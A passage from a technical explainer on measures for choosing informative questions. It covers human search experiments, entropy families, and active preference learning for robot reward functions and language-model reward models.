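Crupi and colleagues analysed 13 comparisons from experiments that used words and numbers. Individual answers were very noisy, so they tried to predict only which feature the group favoured. Many measures predicted this well, including Shannon entropy and entropies with degrees far above the Arimoto curve. Crupi and colleagues suggest that people given explicit numbers are drawn to tests that could make them certain or nearly certain.

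In one comparison, two species are equally common. A feature that occurs in 70% of one species and 30% of the other raises the chance of a correct guess from 50% to 70%. A feature that occurs in 30% of one and 0.01% of the other raises it only to 65%, but finding it makes the answer almost certain. Participants rated the second feature more useful. Certainty also appealed to participants in the condition that became case 3, where one feature allows a correct guess 95% of the time and the other sometimes proves the species but never changes the best guess. After learning from experience, 28 of 29 students preferred the 95% feature, but only 58% did when they read the numbers.

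Shannon entropy predicts the group's choice in all 13 comparisons, so the appeal of certainty is not the only possible explanation. The comparisons are not independent, because six come from a single ranking of four features.

### When some correct answers pay more

In the plankton experiments of 2010, every correct guess counted the same. Meder and Nelson changed the payoffs to see whether people would then look for different information. In both sets of probabilities they used, one feature was better for accuracy, and the other was better for earnings when correct guesses about one species paid more.

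In their first experiment, participants learned to classify plankton with ordinary right-or-wrong feedback. Before the search task, the researchers announced how much correct guesses would earn. Some participants would earn €2 for either species, while others would earn €2 for one species and €1 or €0.20 for the other. Unequal payoffs had no visible effect on which feature participants favoured. The accuracy feature was the favourite of 27 of the 39 participants with equal payoffs and 28 of the 38 with unequal payoffs, although the second group would have earned more by looking at the other feature.

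A preference for accuracy would explain that result, but not the results of the second experiment. Participants first practised maximising their points when the points were unequal, and only 43 of 80 reached the required standard. All 20 participants who then had unequal payoffs in the search task preferred the feature that was better for earnings. Of the 23 who had equal payoffs, 21 still preferred that feature, although it now improved neither their accuracy nor their earnings. With one of the two sets of probabilities, this choice lowered their expected earnings by about €3.60 over ten trials.

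Meder and Nelson conclude that people look for whatever was useful under the payoffs they practised with. If so, Error entropy may have succeeded in the earlier experiments because the training feedback rewarded all correct guesses equally, not because people have a fixed preference about uncertainty. But people can adjust to new payoffs in some other tasks. Meder and Nelson describe rapid-pointing experiments in which participants who had practised without payoffs adapted to them at once and typically earned at least 95% of the possible maximum.

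The researchers then gave the 43 successful learners from the second experiment the same problem in words and numbers. The accuracy feature was the favourite of 11 of 22 learners with equal payoffs and 12 of 19 with unequal payoffs, so again the payoffs had no clear effect.

In other studies, people sought information at the expense of payoffs. *Exploring the space of human exploration using Entropy Mastermind* (Schulz, Bertram and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment by Doug Markant and Todd Gureckis based on the game Battleship. Every query cost money, and the best queries for earnings differed from the most informative ones. Expected information gain best predicted participants' choices. Markant and Gureckis argued that knowing more about the underlying structure is useful whatever the final task is.

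### Guessing games and a medical test

Error entropy also fails to explain how people play guessing games such as the Person Game, because people prefer questions that split the possibilities nearly evenly, and error entropy gives those questions no advantage. In 2014 Nelson, Divjak and colleagues reported that children's sequences of questions are sensitive to the probabilities in their environment, and in 2015 Azzurra Ruggeri and Tania Lombrozo reported that children adapt their questions to search efficiently.

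In 1988, Baron, Beattie and Hershey asked participants to rate medical tests in a fictitious diagnosis problem on a scale from 0 to 1. A test that might confirm the most likely disease but could not change the diagnosis got an average rating of 0.48, compared with 0.09 for an irrelevant test. This difference is hard to explain with Error entropy, which assigns both tests a value of zero.

Psychologists have called this an information bias, because participants valued a test that could not improve the diagnosis. Crupi and colleagues consider the higher rating at least reasonable, since the test can rule out diseases that the patient has a real chance of having. Which view is right depends on whether the doctor can order more tests or adjust the treatment to their confidence in the diagnosis.

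### The case for an Arimoto entropy of order 10

Crupi and colleagues propose an Arimoto entropy with an order of about 10 as a plausible choice for a single widely applicable model. Its high order makes the most likely hypothesis count for much more than the rest, which is needed to fit people's choices in the plankton experiment. Unlike Error entropy, it also slightly favours even splits in the guessing game and assigns some value to a test that cannot change the leading diagnosis.

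The table compares it with Shannon and Error entropy on each type of evidence.

| Evidence | Shannon | Error | Arimoto, order 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of the four cards | Matches | Matches | Matches |
| Plankton: majority choices predicted | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Words and numbers: group preferences predicted | 13 of 13 | 7 of 13, 1 tie | 8 of 13 |
| Guessing game | Even splits | No preference | Even splits, slightly |
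| Medical test compared with an irrelevant one | Higher | Equal | Higher, by very little |

The proposal works well except on the words-and-numbers experiments, which Crupi and colleagues acknowledge call for a different kind of entropy. It also predicts the direction of the medical ratings, but probably not their size. Under the Arimoto entropy, the test that might confirm the leading disease scores 0.002 and settling the diagnosis completely would score 0.40, so the test is worth 0.5% as much as certainty. That is hard to reconcile with ratings of 0.48 and 0.09. Under Shannon entropy, the test is worth 21% as much as certainty.

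Lowering the order helps only a little, because an Arimoto entropy needs an order of nearly 5 to match all eight plankton cases, and at order 5 the test is still worth only about 4% as much as certainty. One formula may not cover both results, since they come from very different tasks, one with hundreds of practice trials and the other with written numbers.

### Asking people how uncertain they are

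In these experiments, researchers inferred a measure of uncertainty from the questions people chose. Crupi and colleagues noted that there was no established method to measure judged uncertainty directly. *Emotion, entropy evaluations and subjective uncertainty* (Bertram, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) took a more direct approach using Entropy Mastermind, a code-breaking game. A computer draws a secret code of three items at random from a jar whose contents the player can see. The player proposes codes and learns how many items are right and how many are in the wrong place.

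Schulz and colleagues asked 109 psychology students which of two jars would make the game harder. One jar had two kinds of item in equal numbers. The other had six kinds, some more common than others. For example, one kind might make up 95% of the items and the other five 1% each. In this case, Shannon entropy is higher for the 50:50 jar, but entropies of order below about 0.55 are higher for the six-kind jar. Only the order affects which jar ranks higher, so a student's answers to four such questions narrow down the order that fits their judgments.

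| Order consistent with the answers | Students | Well-known entropies in this range |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.55 | 42 | Hartley, Origin |
| 0.55 to 0.97 | 19 | None |
| 0.97 to 1.51 | 12 | Shannon |
| 1.51 to 2.59 | 3 | Quadratic |
| Above 2.59 | 6 | Error, Arimoto of order 10 |
| No single order | 27 | None |

About 75% of the students gave answers that fit some order. Only 9 of the 81 possible answer patterns fit one, so random answers would have done so 11% of the time. However, 48 of the 82 students whose answers fit an order gave the same answer to all four questions, as a student making little effort might. Bertram and colleagues note that the students received neither payment nor course credit and may have simply counted the kinds of item in each jar.

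Even so, the results are a problem for any account in which people choose questions to reduce a single kind of felt uncertainty. The plankton experiments pointed to an order of 4 or more, but only 6 of the 109 students gave answers that fit such a high order. One explanation is that people in the plankton task were trying to guess correctly rather than to feel less uncertain. That would also explain why practising with different payoffs changed what they looked at.

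Before answering, some students wrote about an event that had made them angry, proud, anxious or curious. Their answers implied lower orders on average than those of a control group who wrote about a neutral event. Skill with numbers did not predict the order a student's answers implied, and that order did not predict how the student then played the game.

Schulz and colleagues had already tried to identify which entropy best explained individual players' guesses. They fitted 121 combinations of order and degree to each of 34 students who had played at least five games. In every version, the value of a guess was its chance of being the right code plus a bonus for the entropy it was expected to remove. The models predicted the guesses only slightly better than chance, with average scores between 0.038 and 0.045 on a scale where 0 is random choice and 1 is perfect prediction. Lower degrees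 fitted somewhat better, and the order made no meaningful difference. With 216 possible codes to choose from at every turn, players may have used shortcuts that no entropy captures.

Experience might change such judgments. *Playing Entropy Mastermind can Foster Children’s Information-Theoretical Intuitions* (Özel, Nelson and colleagues, 2021) describes using the game in a primary school to develop children's sense of entropy. If practice does improve these intuitions, an order measured in beginners may not apply to experienced players.

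### From human questioners to an AI that asks

In these experiments, participants asked about plankton, diseases and cards, whereas an assistant asks users about their own wishes. A user may misunderstand a question, lose patience or form an opinion while answering. An assistant's answer model has to represent how reliably people answer questions about what they want, and the experiments contain no evidence about this. They therefore do not establish that an assistant should choose its questions with the entropy that best fits people. One argument for doing so is that people have had a lifetime of practice at finding things out, so their habits may be well suited to the problem.

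A measure can also fit people's behaviour well and still be a poor one to use. In the plankton task of 2010, participants could look at one feature, then had to guess, and all mistakes were equally bad. Nelson and colleagues note that probability gain is by definition optimal in that situation. Most participants chose well, but a designer could have worked out the right measure from the task alone. When Meder and Nelson changed the payoffs, participants kept looking for what had been useful before. An assistant that imitated them would keep asking the questions that suited its old task, whereas one that scores questions by their value of information can recalculate as soon as the losses change. Copying people's search habits would therefore serve the dinner assistant poorly if it learned that a mistake about nuts could be dangerous.

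The Arimoto entropy of order 10 has mathematical advantages, such as never giving a question a negative expected score. These may be good reasons for an assistant to use it, but they don't depend on how people choose questions.

It also matters which people an assistant would imitate, because a majority can hide a consistent minority. Crupi and colleagues fitted their measures to group results and state that individuals still need to be studied. In the first plankton condition, the median student looked at the accuracy feature on 97% of trials but the average was only 77%, which suggests that a few students nearly always looked at the other feature. An entropy that predicts the majority's choice describes those students badly. The orders that Bertram and colleagues inferred varied even more.

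The experiments are more useful for predicting how people will judge questions. A user may wonder why the dinner assistant is asking something that seems unrelated to dinner. The medical ratings suggest that people can see the point of a question that might confirm the current best guess, even if no answer could change that guess. The guessing games suggest that people would find "Does it contain meat?" a more natural opening than "Is it the lasagne?" These are only hypotheses about assistants, because the participants were judging tests they might use themselves. Predicting how users react to being asked questions requires separate evidence.

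A model of how people choose questions could also help an assistant interpret what its user asks. Someone who asks whether a sauce contains nut oil before asking about taste or cooking time has probably revealed something about their priorities. To use that evidence, the assistant must estimate which questions people with different concerns tend to ask, so it needs a model that fits how people actually behave, including their mistakes. The model should allow for differences between users and for what each has learned from experience.

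The results also suggest that designers can be misled if they choose a measure by checking whether its questions look sensible. Designers usually see the probabilities as numbers on a page, and in that format participants' choices were noisy and did not match what the same people chose after practice. Shannon entropy predicted all 13 group preferences in that format, so its questions may well look right to a designer reading a table, even when another question would lead to a better dinner.

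## Learning reward functions from comparisons

So far the dinner assistant has chosen among three hypotheses, but a user may care about speed, health and novelty at once, to different degrees. Roboticists face this version of the problem when a robot must trade speed against safety or comfort. Between 2017 and 2024 they compared several acquisition functions, and researchers have since run similar tests on language models.

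### Weights, trajectories and samples

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, describe a robot's behaviour as a trajectory, the complete sequence of its states and actions during a task. Each trajectory ξ has a list of features Φ(ξ). For a simulated car, these are its distance from the middle of the lane, its speed, its heading and its smallest distance to another vehicle. The reward of a trajectory is a weighted sum of its features:

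R(ξ) = w₁Φ₁(ξ) + w₂Φ₂(ξ) + …

A preference hypothesis is now a list of weights w, one for each feature. A question is a pair of trajectories, and the user says which is better. The usual answer model is Bradley–Terry, with each trajectory's reward as its utility.

For example, suppose overtaking scores 4 for speed and 1 for distance from other cars, while staying behind scores 1 and 4. A passenger with weights of 0.8 for speed and 0.2 for distance gets 1.8 more reward from overtaking, and chooses it with probability 0.86. With the weights reversed, the probability is 0.14, and with equal weights it is 0.50.

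There are infinitely many possible weights, so the system can't list a probability for each. Instead, it draws a random sample of weights from its belief, with more likely weights turning up more often, and averages over the sample. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) drew 1,000 weight vectors at a time and used them to score 500,000 random pairs of trajectories.

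### Volume removal

In 2017, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues proposed scoring each pair by volume removal, which leaves out the last step of Bayes' rule, the rescaling that makes the probabilities sum to one. The belief has a total of 1 before the question and P(q) after the answer q, where P(q) is the overall probability that the system gave to that answer. The answer has therefore removed 1 − P(q). Averaged over the possible answers, this gives

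expected volume removed = Σ P(q) × (1 − P(q)) = 1 − Σ P(q)²

which is the Quadratic entropy of the predicted answer. In the first dinner example, the user chose the omelette with probability 0.576 and the stew with probability 0.424, so that question would remove 0.488 on average.

Bıyık and Sadigh use a more cautious version that counts only the smaller of the two possible removals. This equals 1 − max P(q), the Error entropy of the predicted answer, which is 0.424 for the omelette question. With two possible answers, both versions rank questions in the same order, because both scores rise as the answers become more equally likely.

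These entropy interpretations are derived from the published formulas and hold only if the answer probabilities sum to 1. To speed up sampling, Bıyık and Sadigh replace the Bradley–Terry probability with the smaller of 1 and exp(reward gap), where the gap is positive if the chosen trajectory is the better one. The values for a question's two answers then sum to more than 1, so the removals are no longer entropies.

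### Why two identical options get the top score

If the robot shows the same trajectory twice and asks which is better, each answer has a probability of 0.5 whatever the user's weights are, so the robot learns nothing from the answer. Yet the expected volume removed is 0.5, the maximum for a question with two answers. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with identical options always maximizes this measure.

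The same flaw undermines a theoretical advantage of volume removal. A system that greedily chooses questions by this measure is guaranteed to remove nearly as much volume as the best possible plan, while expected information gain has no comparable guarantee. But ten comparisons between identical options would remove more than 99.9% of the volume without changing the belief. Bıyık and colleagues therefore note that the guarantee is a poor indication of learning.

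Even when two options differ, they make a poor question if the person can't tell them apart. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a car learning how fast its passenger likes to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 mph. A choice between 24.9 and 25.1 mph would split the range in half, but the passenger couldn't tell the two speeds apart.

Expected information gain avoids this by subtracting the noise. As in the Twenty Questions example, it equals the entropy of the predicted answer minus the average entropy that would remain if the weights were known. For identical options both terms are ln 2, and the score is 0. Now take a divisive question, to which half the belief gives the answer "A" with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. The answer is just as unpredictable overall, but most of that unpredictability comes from not knowing the weights:

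| Score | Identical options | Divisive question |
|---|---|---|
| Expected volume removed (Quadratic entropy of the answer) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Smallest volume removed (Error entropy of the answer) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shannon entropy of the answer, in nats | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Expected information gain, in nats | 0 | 0.368 |
| Quadratic entropy of the answer, minus expected noise | 0 | 0.32 |

Volume removal fails because it doesn't subtract the noise in the answer. The same omission makes Shannon entropy fail, while quadratic entropy works once the noise is subtracted. Subtracting it takes little extra computation, since Bıyık and colleagues point out that information gain and volume removal need the same order of computation.

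The approximation in Bıyık and Sadigh happens to fix the problem in another way. When the options are identical, the reward gap is 0 and both answers get the value 1, so the question removes no volume, while the divisive question removes 0.44. A system that used the approximation for scoring as well as sampling would therefore avoid asking about identical options.

Even after the noise is subtracted, different entropies can rank questions differently. With two answers, the corrected Quadratic score is twice the variance of the answer probability across the belief. Suppose the probability of answering "A" to one question is 0.85 under half the belief and 0.15 under the other half. For a second question, "A" is certain under a tenth of the belief and "B" is certain under the rest. The first question scores higher under the corrected Quadratic measure (0.245 to 0.18), but the second scores higher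 under Shannon's (0.325 to 0.270).

### Uncertainty about preferences and uncertainty about answers

A designer can measure how much the answer to a question reduces uncertainty about the preferences, or how much knowing the preferences would reduce uncertainty about the answer. The two scores are equal with Shannon entropy but generally differ with other entropies, so a description of a system that uses Quadratic or Error entropy also needs to state which score it uses.

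The reduction in quadratic entropy from asking a question can depend on whether the entropy is that of the preferences or that of the answer. For example, an error-free question might separate the first of three equally likely hypotheses about the preferences from the other two. The quadratic entropy of the preferences starts at 2/3. The answer lowers it to 0 with probability 1/3 and to 1/2 with probability 2/3, an average of 1/3, so the expected reduction is 1/3. The quadratic entropy of the answer starts at 1 − (1/9 + 4/9) = 4/9 and would fall to 0 if the hypothesis were known, so the reduction is 4/9. With Shannon entropy, the reduction is 0.637 nats in both cases.

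Measuring uncertainty about the answer instead of the dish can change which question ranks first. In the guessing game with 20 dishes, splitting the dishes evenly and asking about a single dish both score 0.05 under either Quadratic or Error entropy when we measure uncertainty about the dish. When we measure uncertainty about the answer, the even split scores 0.5 under either entropy, while the question about one dish scores 0.095 under Quadratic entropy and 0.05 under Error entropy. Volume removal would therefore choose the even split.

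Scores for successive questions also add up to the total reduction in uncertainty about the preferences only on the preference side. With the three hypotheses, the initial uncertainty is 2/3, and a second question can separate the two hypotheses that may remain after the first. On the preference side, the first question scores 1/3 and the second adds an average of 1/3, for a total of 2/3. On the answer side, the total is 4/9 + 1/3, or 7/9, which is more than the initial uncertainty about the preferences. The link between an entropy and the loss from a final decision also applies to the preference side, because the decision depends on what the user wants, not on what the user will say.

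### Information gain against volume removal

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules on four simulated tasks: an abstract linear system, driving, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching for a goal with a robot arm. They ran each task 100 times with randomly generated true weights and measured how closely the direction of the learned weights matched that of the true weights. Learning was faster with information gain on all four tasks. Simulated users also chose the lower-reward trajectory less often when the questions were selected by information gain, especially early on.

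In some runs, users could also answer "About equal". This helped volume removal, because identical options no longer had the highest possible score, but information gain still learned faster. The paper's answer model suggests this is because volume removal would still choose identical options over the divisive question from the table, by a narrow margin. With the setting used in the experiments, users shown identical options say "About equal" with probability 0.46 and choose each option with probability 0.27. The expected volume removed is then 0.642, close to the maximum of 0.667 for three answers, while the divisive question removes 0.637 if it also offers "About equal".

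The simulated users answered according to the same model that the system used to choose questions, which favours a rule that relies on that model to predict noise. The user studies are a better test in this respect. Fifteen people took part in the driving and tossing studies, and 12 in a study with a real Fetch robot arm. In each study, each participant answered 30 questions in random order, 15 chosen by each rule, without knowing which rule chose each one.

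Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three studies (p < 0.005). In the driving and tossing studies, they also reported significantly fewer cases where they couldn't tell the options apart. At the end of these two studies, participants watched one trajectory optimised for the weights learned by each rule, and on average they preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05). The samples are small. Participants also expressed this final preference by rating their agreement that trajectory A, the information-gain one, matched their preferences better, so a general tendency to agree would have favoured information gain.

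A good starting belief can save more questions than either rule. In separate simulations that used volume removal, Bıyık and colleagues first gave the system one demonstration of the desired behaviour. With that demonstration, the system learned as much from ten comparisons as it did without it from 30 in driving, 35 in landing a spacecraft and 20 in reaching with the arm. But on the reaching task, where good demonstrations are hard to give, three demonstrations produced worse results than one.

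### Do the exact weights matter?

Information gain measures the reduction in all uncertainty about the weights, including uncertainty between weights that lead to the same behaviour. Suppose a robot considers four weight vectors equally likely. Under the first two it should take the left route, and under the other two the right route. One error-free question separates the first and third vectors from the second and fourth. Another separates the first two from the last two. The robot learns which route to take only from the second question, although both questions reduce Shannon entropy by ln 2 nats and also tie under every other entropy in the Sharma-Mittal family.

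Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, found that many different reward weights led to almost the same driving in a simulator. They drew 3,000 random weight vectors and compared the best path for each with the best path for a given user. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the paths clustered around a few values.

They proposed choosing questions by regret, which is how much worse a path is for the user than the user's best path. Their rule works as follows:

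1. Take two weight vectors from the sample and find the best path for each.
2. Calculate the regret of following the first path if the second weights are correct, and the regret of following the second path if the first weights are correct.
3. Add the two regrets and multiply the sum by the probabilities of both weight vectors.
4. Show the user the two paths with the highest result.

The rule never compares two weight vectors with the same best path, because the regret between them is zero. The chosen paths also tend to differ a lot in reward, which makes the question easy to answer. However, the rule is a heuristic for reducing the largest likely error and does not calculate the value of information.

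Wilde and colleagues compared it with the information-gain rule on three simulated tasks, with ten questions per run. They measured path error, which is the learned path's extra cost to the user as a fraction of the lowest possible cost.

| Task | Correct answers, information gain | Correct answers, regret | Path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, 4 features | 84% | 94% | About the same for both rules |
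| Driving, additional features | 92% | 96% | Regret: mean and median near 0 after 8 questions. Information gain: median about 0.05 after 10 |
| Mobile robot avoiding certain areas, 19 features | 99% | 99% | Regret: near 0 in almost all runs after 5 questions. Information gain: mean still about 0.15 after 8 |

In the simplest driving task, choosing questions by information gain gave more accurate estimates of the weights, but the car drove no better. Choosing them by regret showed an advantage when there were more weights to learn. All of these results came from simulations, and Wilde and colleagues leave a user study to future work.

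Wilde and colleagues also tested whether accurate weights help in situations the robot has not yet met, which would be an argument for information gain. When they changed the other car's starting position, path error in the new situations had a correlation of 0.92 with path error in the original one and 0.28 with weight error. With the additional features, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27. On the mobile-robot task, neither measure predicted performance between new start and goal points, because a route through one part of the building reveals little about the user's wishes for another.

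The regret rule needs the best path for every weight vector it considers, which can be expensive to find. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, removed this requirement. The designer supplies a function f(w, w′) that measures how well two reward functions agree on whatever matters for the task. The system then chooses the question after which two weight vectors drawn at random from its belief should agree most. The score is

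Σ over q of E[P(q | w) × P(q | w′) × f(w, w′)] / P(q)

where E is an average over pairs of weight vectors from the current belief. The system can use one sample for all candidate questions, so it does not need a new sample for each possible answer.

If f is 0 when two weight vectors are the same and −1 when they differ, the average disagreement is the chance that two random draws differ, which is the quadratic entropy, 1 − Σ p². The rule then chooses the question that most reduces the quadratic entropy of the preferences. If f is also 0 for different weights that lead to the same route, the two questions in the left-or-right example score differently, because the first leaves the average disagreement at 0.5 and the second reduces it to zero. Ellis and colleagues show that expected information gain is also a special case of this formula, although f then has to depend on the answers collected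 so far.

A designer could keep Shannon entropy and get a similar benefit by measuring uncertainty about the best route instead of about the weights. Ellis and colleagues mention an earlier method of this kind, which maximises information about the differences between plausible best policies.

Some choices of f give a useful answer a negative score. Suppose five reward functions form a group of two and a group of three. Any two in the same group disagree by 2, and any two from different groups disagree by 1. If the groups are equally likely, the average disagreement is 1.08. Learning which group is correct raises it to 1.17 on average, so the system would avoid asking, even at some loss. This cannot happen when disagreement is measured by ordinary straight-line distance, which one of the paper's three agreement measures uses.

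That measure compares how strongly two reward functions favour each trajectory in a set. Another checks whether they predict the same answers to comparisons, and the last is an existing distance between reward functions called EPIC. Ellis and colleagues tested the rule on three tasks in which the system learned in one setting and had to perform in another:

- In a synthetic task with 15 features, ten features had a different distribution in the new setting.
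- In a feeding task, the system asked questions about one model of robot arm and used the learned reward on a different model.
- In a writing task, it asked for comparisons of comments from a Reddit forum on veterinary questions and then judged comments from a philosophy forum.

The new rules beat information gain on all three tasks, by up to 85%. However, the designer could build examples from the new setting into f, and the information-gain rule had no access to them. The results therefore reflect both the benefit of knowing where the system will work and the benefit of ignoring irrelevant weights. The answers were simulated, and about 95% of them were correct. In the writing task, the rule based on predicted answers even beat the rule based on trajectory strengths on the trajectory-strength measure. Ellis and colleagues suggest this may be because the questions were chosen greedily.

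### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models collect comparisons for the same purpose. People read two responses to a prompt and choose the better one, and the developer fits a reward model, a network that predicts these choices. The developer then trains the language model using the reward model's scores. In many reward models, the last step is again a weighted sum of features, but the features are hundreds or thousands of numbers that a neural network computes from the text.

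Earlier work had used information gain to choose comparisons. Houlsby and colleagues' rule, *BALD*, scores each pair of responses separately, so a batch of high-scoring pairs can contain many that provide nearly the same information. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) added a bonus for varied prompts. In tests with random selection and BALD as baselines, the new rule reduced the number of comparisons needed by 33% on a set of Reddit posts and 68% on news articles.

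Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compared eight rules and found that an idea from classical statistics, D-optimal design, worked best. It uses Fisher information, which measures how precisely a set of answers would determine the weights. With a single feature, one comparison contributes

(difference in the feature)² × p × (1 − p)

where p is the predicted probability that the person chooses the first response. The factor p(1 − p) is half the Quadratic entropy of the predicted answer, so it is largest for a coin toss. The first factor is zero for identical responses. If the current estimate of the weight is 1, the product is 0 for no difference, 0.20 for a difference of 1 and 0.44 for a difference of 2.4, where it peaks. It then falls to 0.17 for a difference of 5, because the answer has become too predictable. The most informative comparison is therefore one that the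 person answers the expected way about 92% of the time.

With many features, the contributions add up to a matrix. D-optimal design chooses the batch that maximizes this matrix's determinant, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible. This region comes from the properly rescaled belief, so a meaningless question leaves it unchanged.

Shen and colleagues used a strong existing reward model in place of human judges in their tests. Each round began with 500 prompts and ten responses to each, from which the rules selected 125 to 1,000 comparisons. They used responses from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and two datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. They checked how well each learned reward model ranked 500 new responses to a prompt and how good its top choice was.

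D-optimal design and a variant that takes earlier answers into account did better than the other six rules on both measures, and their results varied less between runs. Shen and colleagues show the advantage in learning curves but don't give a single percentage for it. The other six rules included choosing the pairs closest to 50:50, choosing those with the largest predicted difference in reward, and BatchBALD, a version of information gain that scores whole batches. The two best rules improved further with smaller batches and more frequent retraining.

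The variant that accounts for earlier answers approximates information gain, so the result is not necessarily evidence against that measure. If the belief about the last-layer weights is roughly Gaussian, its Shannon entropy depends only on the determinant of its covariance matrix, so minimising the determinant minimises the expected entropy. BatchBALD has the same goal but uses a Bayesian model of the whole network. Shen and colleagues suggest that their method is more robust because it models uncertainty only in the last layer and simply fits the others.

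In this approximation, all Sharma-Mittal entropies of positive order choose the same comparisons. The covariance after a comparison doesn't depend on which answer the person gives, and for a Gaussian, the continuous counterpart of the effective number of hypotheses is proportional to the square root of the covariance's determinant at every positive order. For the choice of entropy to matter, a designer must represent the belief in more detail, for example with a sample of weights.

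Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that D-optimal design still aims at the wrong target. It reduces uncertainty about all the weights, whereas they want the reward model to pick the better response in every pair. Suppose the estimated reward gap is 3 ± 2 for one pair and 0.2 ± 1 for another. The first estimate is less precise, but the gap is clearly positive, so there is nothing left to settle. The second gap could have either sign. Their rule chooses the pair with the largest value of

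uncertainty about the gap − size of the estimated gap

which is −1 for the first pair and 0.8 for the second. Identical responses score zero.

In a simple theoretical case, each of d weights has its own comparison, and all the reward gaps are 1 except for one small gap ε. A method that only reduces the largest uncertainty needs on the order of d/ε² answers, because it keeps asking about every weight until it has resolved the smallest gap. The new rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε² answers. With 100 weights and a small gap of 0.1, the first method needs 10,000 answers and the new rule needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

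Zhao and Jun tested the rule with recorded human choices from Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. Over 50 runs, reward models learned with the rule predicted new choices more accurately on average than those learned with five alternatives. D-optimal design did well early on but then improved slowly, while choosing the pairs closest to 50:50 started slowly and nearly caught up. The learned reward models also chose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models judged these choices, and the results favoured the new rule over every alternative at all three labelling budgets. The advantage over D-optimal design was among the smaller ones, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

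Zhao and Jun's target is open to question because it counts every misordered pair equally. A reward gap of 0.1 takes about 100 times as many answers to settle as a gap of 1, yet misordering the pair gives the user only a slightly worse response. A rule based on regret would accept some of these mistakes and use the questions elsewhere. But Zhao and Jun's rule would suit a reward model that has to rank responses finely.

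A greedy system does not always do better by choosing questions for their expected effect on the final goal. In the essay-ranking simulations by Jayasinghe and colleagues, two rules were based on predicting, one step ahead, how a comparison would change the ranking or reduce uncertainty about it. Both were among the rules that did worse than the simple entropy score at low and moderate noise.

Active selection may also be unnecessary. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared one active rule with random selection in online direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on comparisons of its own responses without a separate reward model. The experiments used four models with up to 7 billion parameters, and AI judges in place of people. The active rule barely changed how often the judges preferred the trained model to the original, and each cycle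 took about 20 times as long as with random selection.

The one clear benefit of active selection was stability. When Gemma-2B was trained to be harmless using random pairs, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, because training collapsed in some runs. With active selection, the average changes were +0.1 and −0.4 points. The stronger models benefited much less from active selection.

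This is good evidence against that rule, but weaker evidence against information gain. The rule first chose the prompts for which the model's responses were least predictable, then the pairs of responses with the largest predicted difference in reward. When that difference is very large, the answer is so predictable that it carries little Fisher information. Choosing pairs by the largest difference also did worse than D-optimal design in tests by Shen and colleagues. Oh and colleagues offer a broader explanation, that a modern language model already produces varied and relevant responses, so random pairs contain most of what it needs to learn. That would apply to other rules too, but less to an assistant that is learning one person's tastes and can ask only a few questions.

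AI judges introduce another risk because their mistakes can follow a pattern. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) shows that errors that cancel out under the usual mix of comparisons can stop cancelling under active selection. Suppose a judge overrates long answers to coding questions and underrates them by the same amount elsewhere. In a balanced random sample, the errors roughly cancel. If the selection rule rates coding questions as more informative and mostly selects those, the reward model will learn to favor long answers.

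## Changing the order when the prior or the answer model is wrong

A question's expected entropy reduction is an average over the system's own probabilities, so it is only as reliable as the prior and the answer model. A prior based on what the user ordered before misleads an assistant when the user wants something new, and users may contradict themselves more often than the answer model predicts. Researchers have tried lower-order entropies to address both problems.

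### How a misleading prior wastes questions

Suppose a user nearly always orders lasagne or curry. The assistant gives lasagne a probability of 0.50, curry 0.45 and ramen 0.05, but tonight the user wants ramen. The assistant can ask about one dish at a time, as in "Is it the lasagne?", and each answer is correct with probability 0.8. The expected information gain is 0.278 bits for the lasagne question, 0.275 for curry and 0.056 for ramen. If every answer happens to be correct, the conversation goes like this:

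| Question | Answer | Lasagne | Curry | Ramen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Start) | | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Lasagne? | No | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Curry? | No | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Lasagne? | No | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Curry? | No | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.46 |

The assistant first asks about ramen in the fifth question. Two questions about ramen, both answered "yes", would have led to the same probabilities as the first four questions.

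*Active recursive Bayesian inference using Rényi information measures* (Marghi, Koçanaoğulları and colleagues, 2020) describes the same zigzag between two wrong candidates. It cites earlier proofs that, under certain assumptions, the common greedy rules all end up asking about the hypotheses that are currently most probable. That is sensible when the prior is right, because if only 5% of such users want ramen, asking about ramen first wastes a question on the other 95%.

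### One order for asking, another for stopping

Marghi and colleagues use Rényi entropy both to choose questions and to decide when to stop, with a separate order for each. The system asks the question with the lowest expected Rényi entropy after the answer, and stops when the current Rényi entropy falls below a threshold. The usual approach, which chooses questions by expected information gain and stops once the leading hypothesis is probable enough, is the special case where the question order is 1 and the stopping order is infinite.

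The stopping order matters more than it might seem. Suppose there are 30 candidate dishes and the designer wants the assistant to stop whenever one of them reaches 0.80, however the other 0.20 is distributed. The threshold must then be the entropy of a belief with 0.80 on one dish and the rest spread evenly over the other 29. At low orders, much less decided beliefs also meet that threshold:

| Stopping order | Effective number of hypotheses at the threshold | A belief that would also end the questions |
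|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.9 | Ten dishes equally likely |
| 1 | 3.2 | Three dishes equally likely |
| 2 | 1.56 | 0.77 on one dish, 0.23 on another |
| Infinite | 1.25 | None with a leader below 0.80 |

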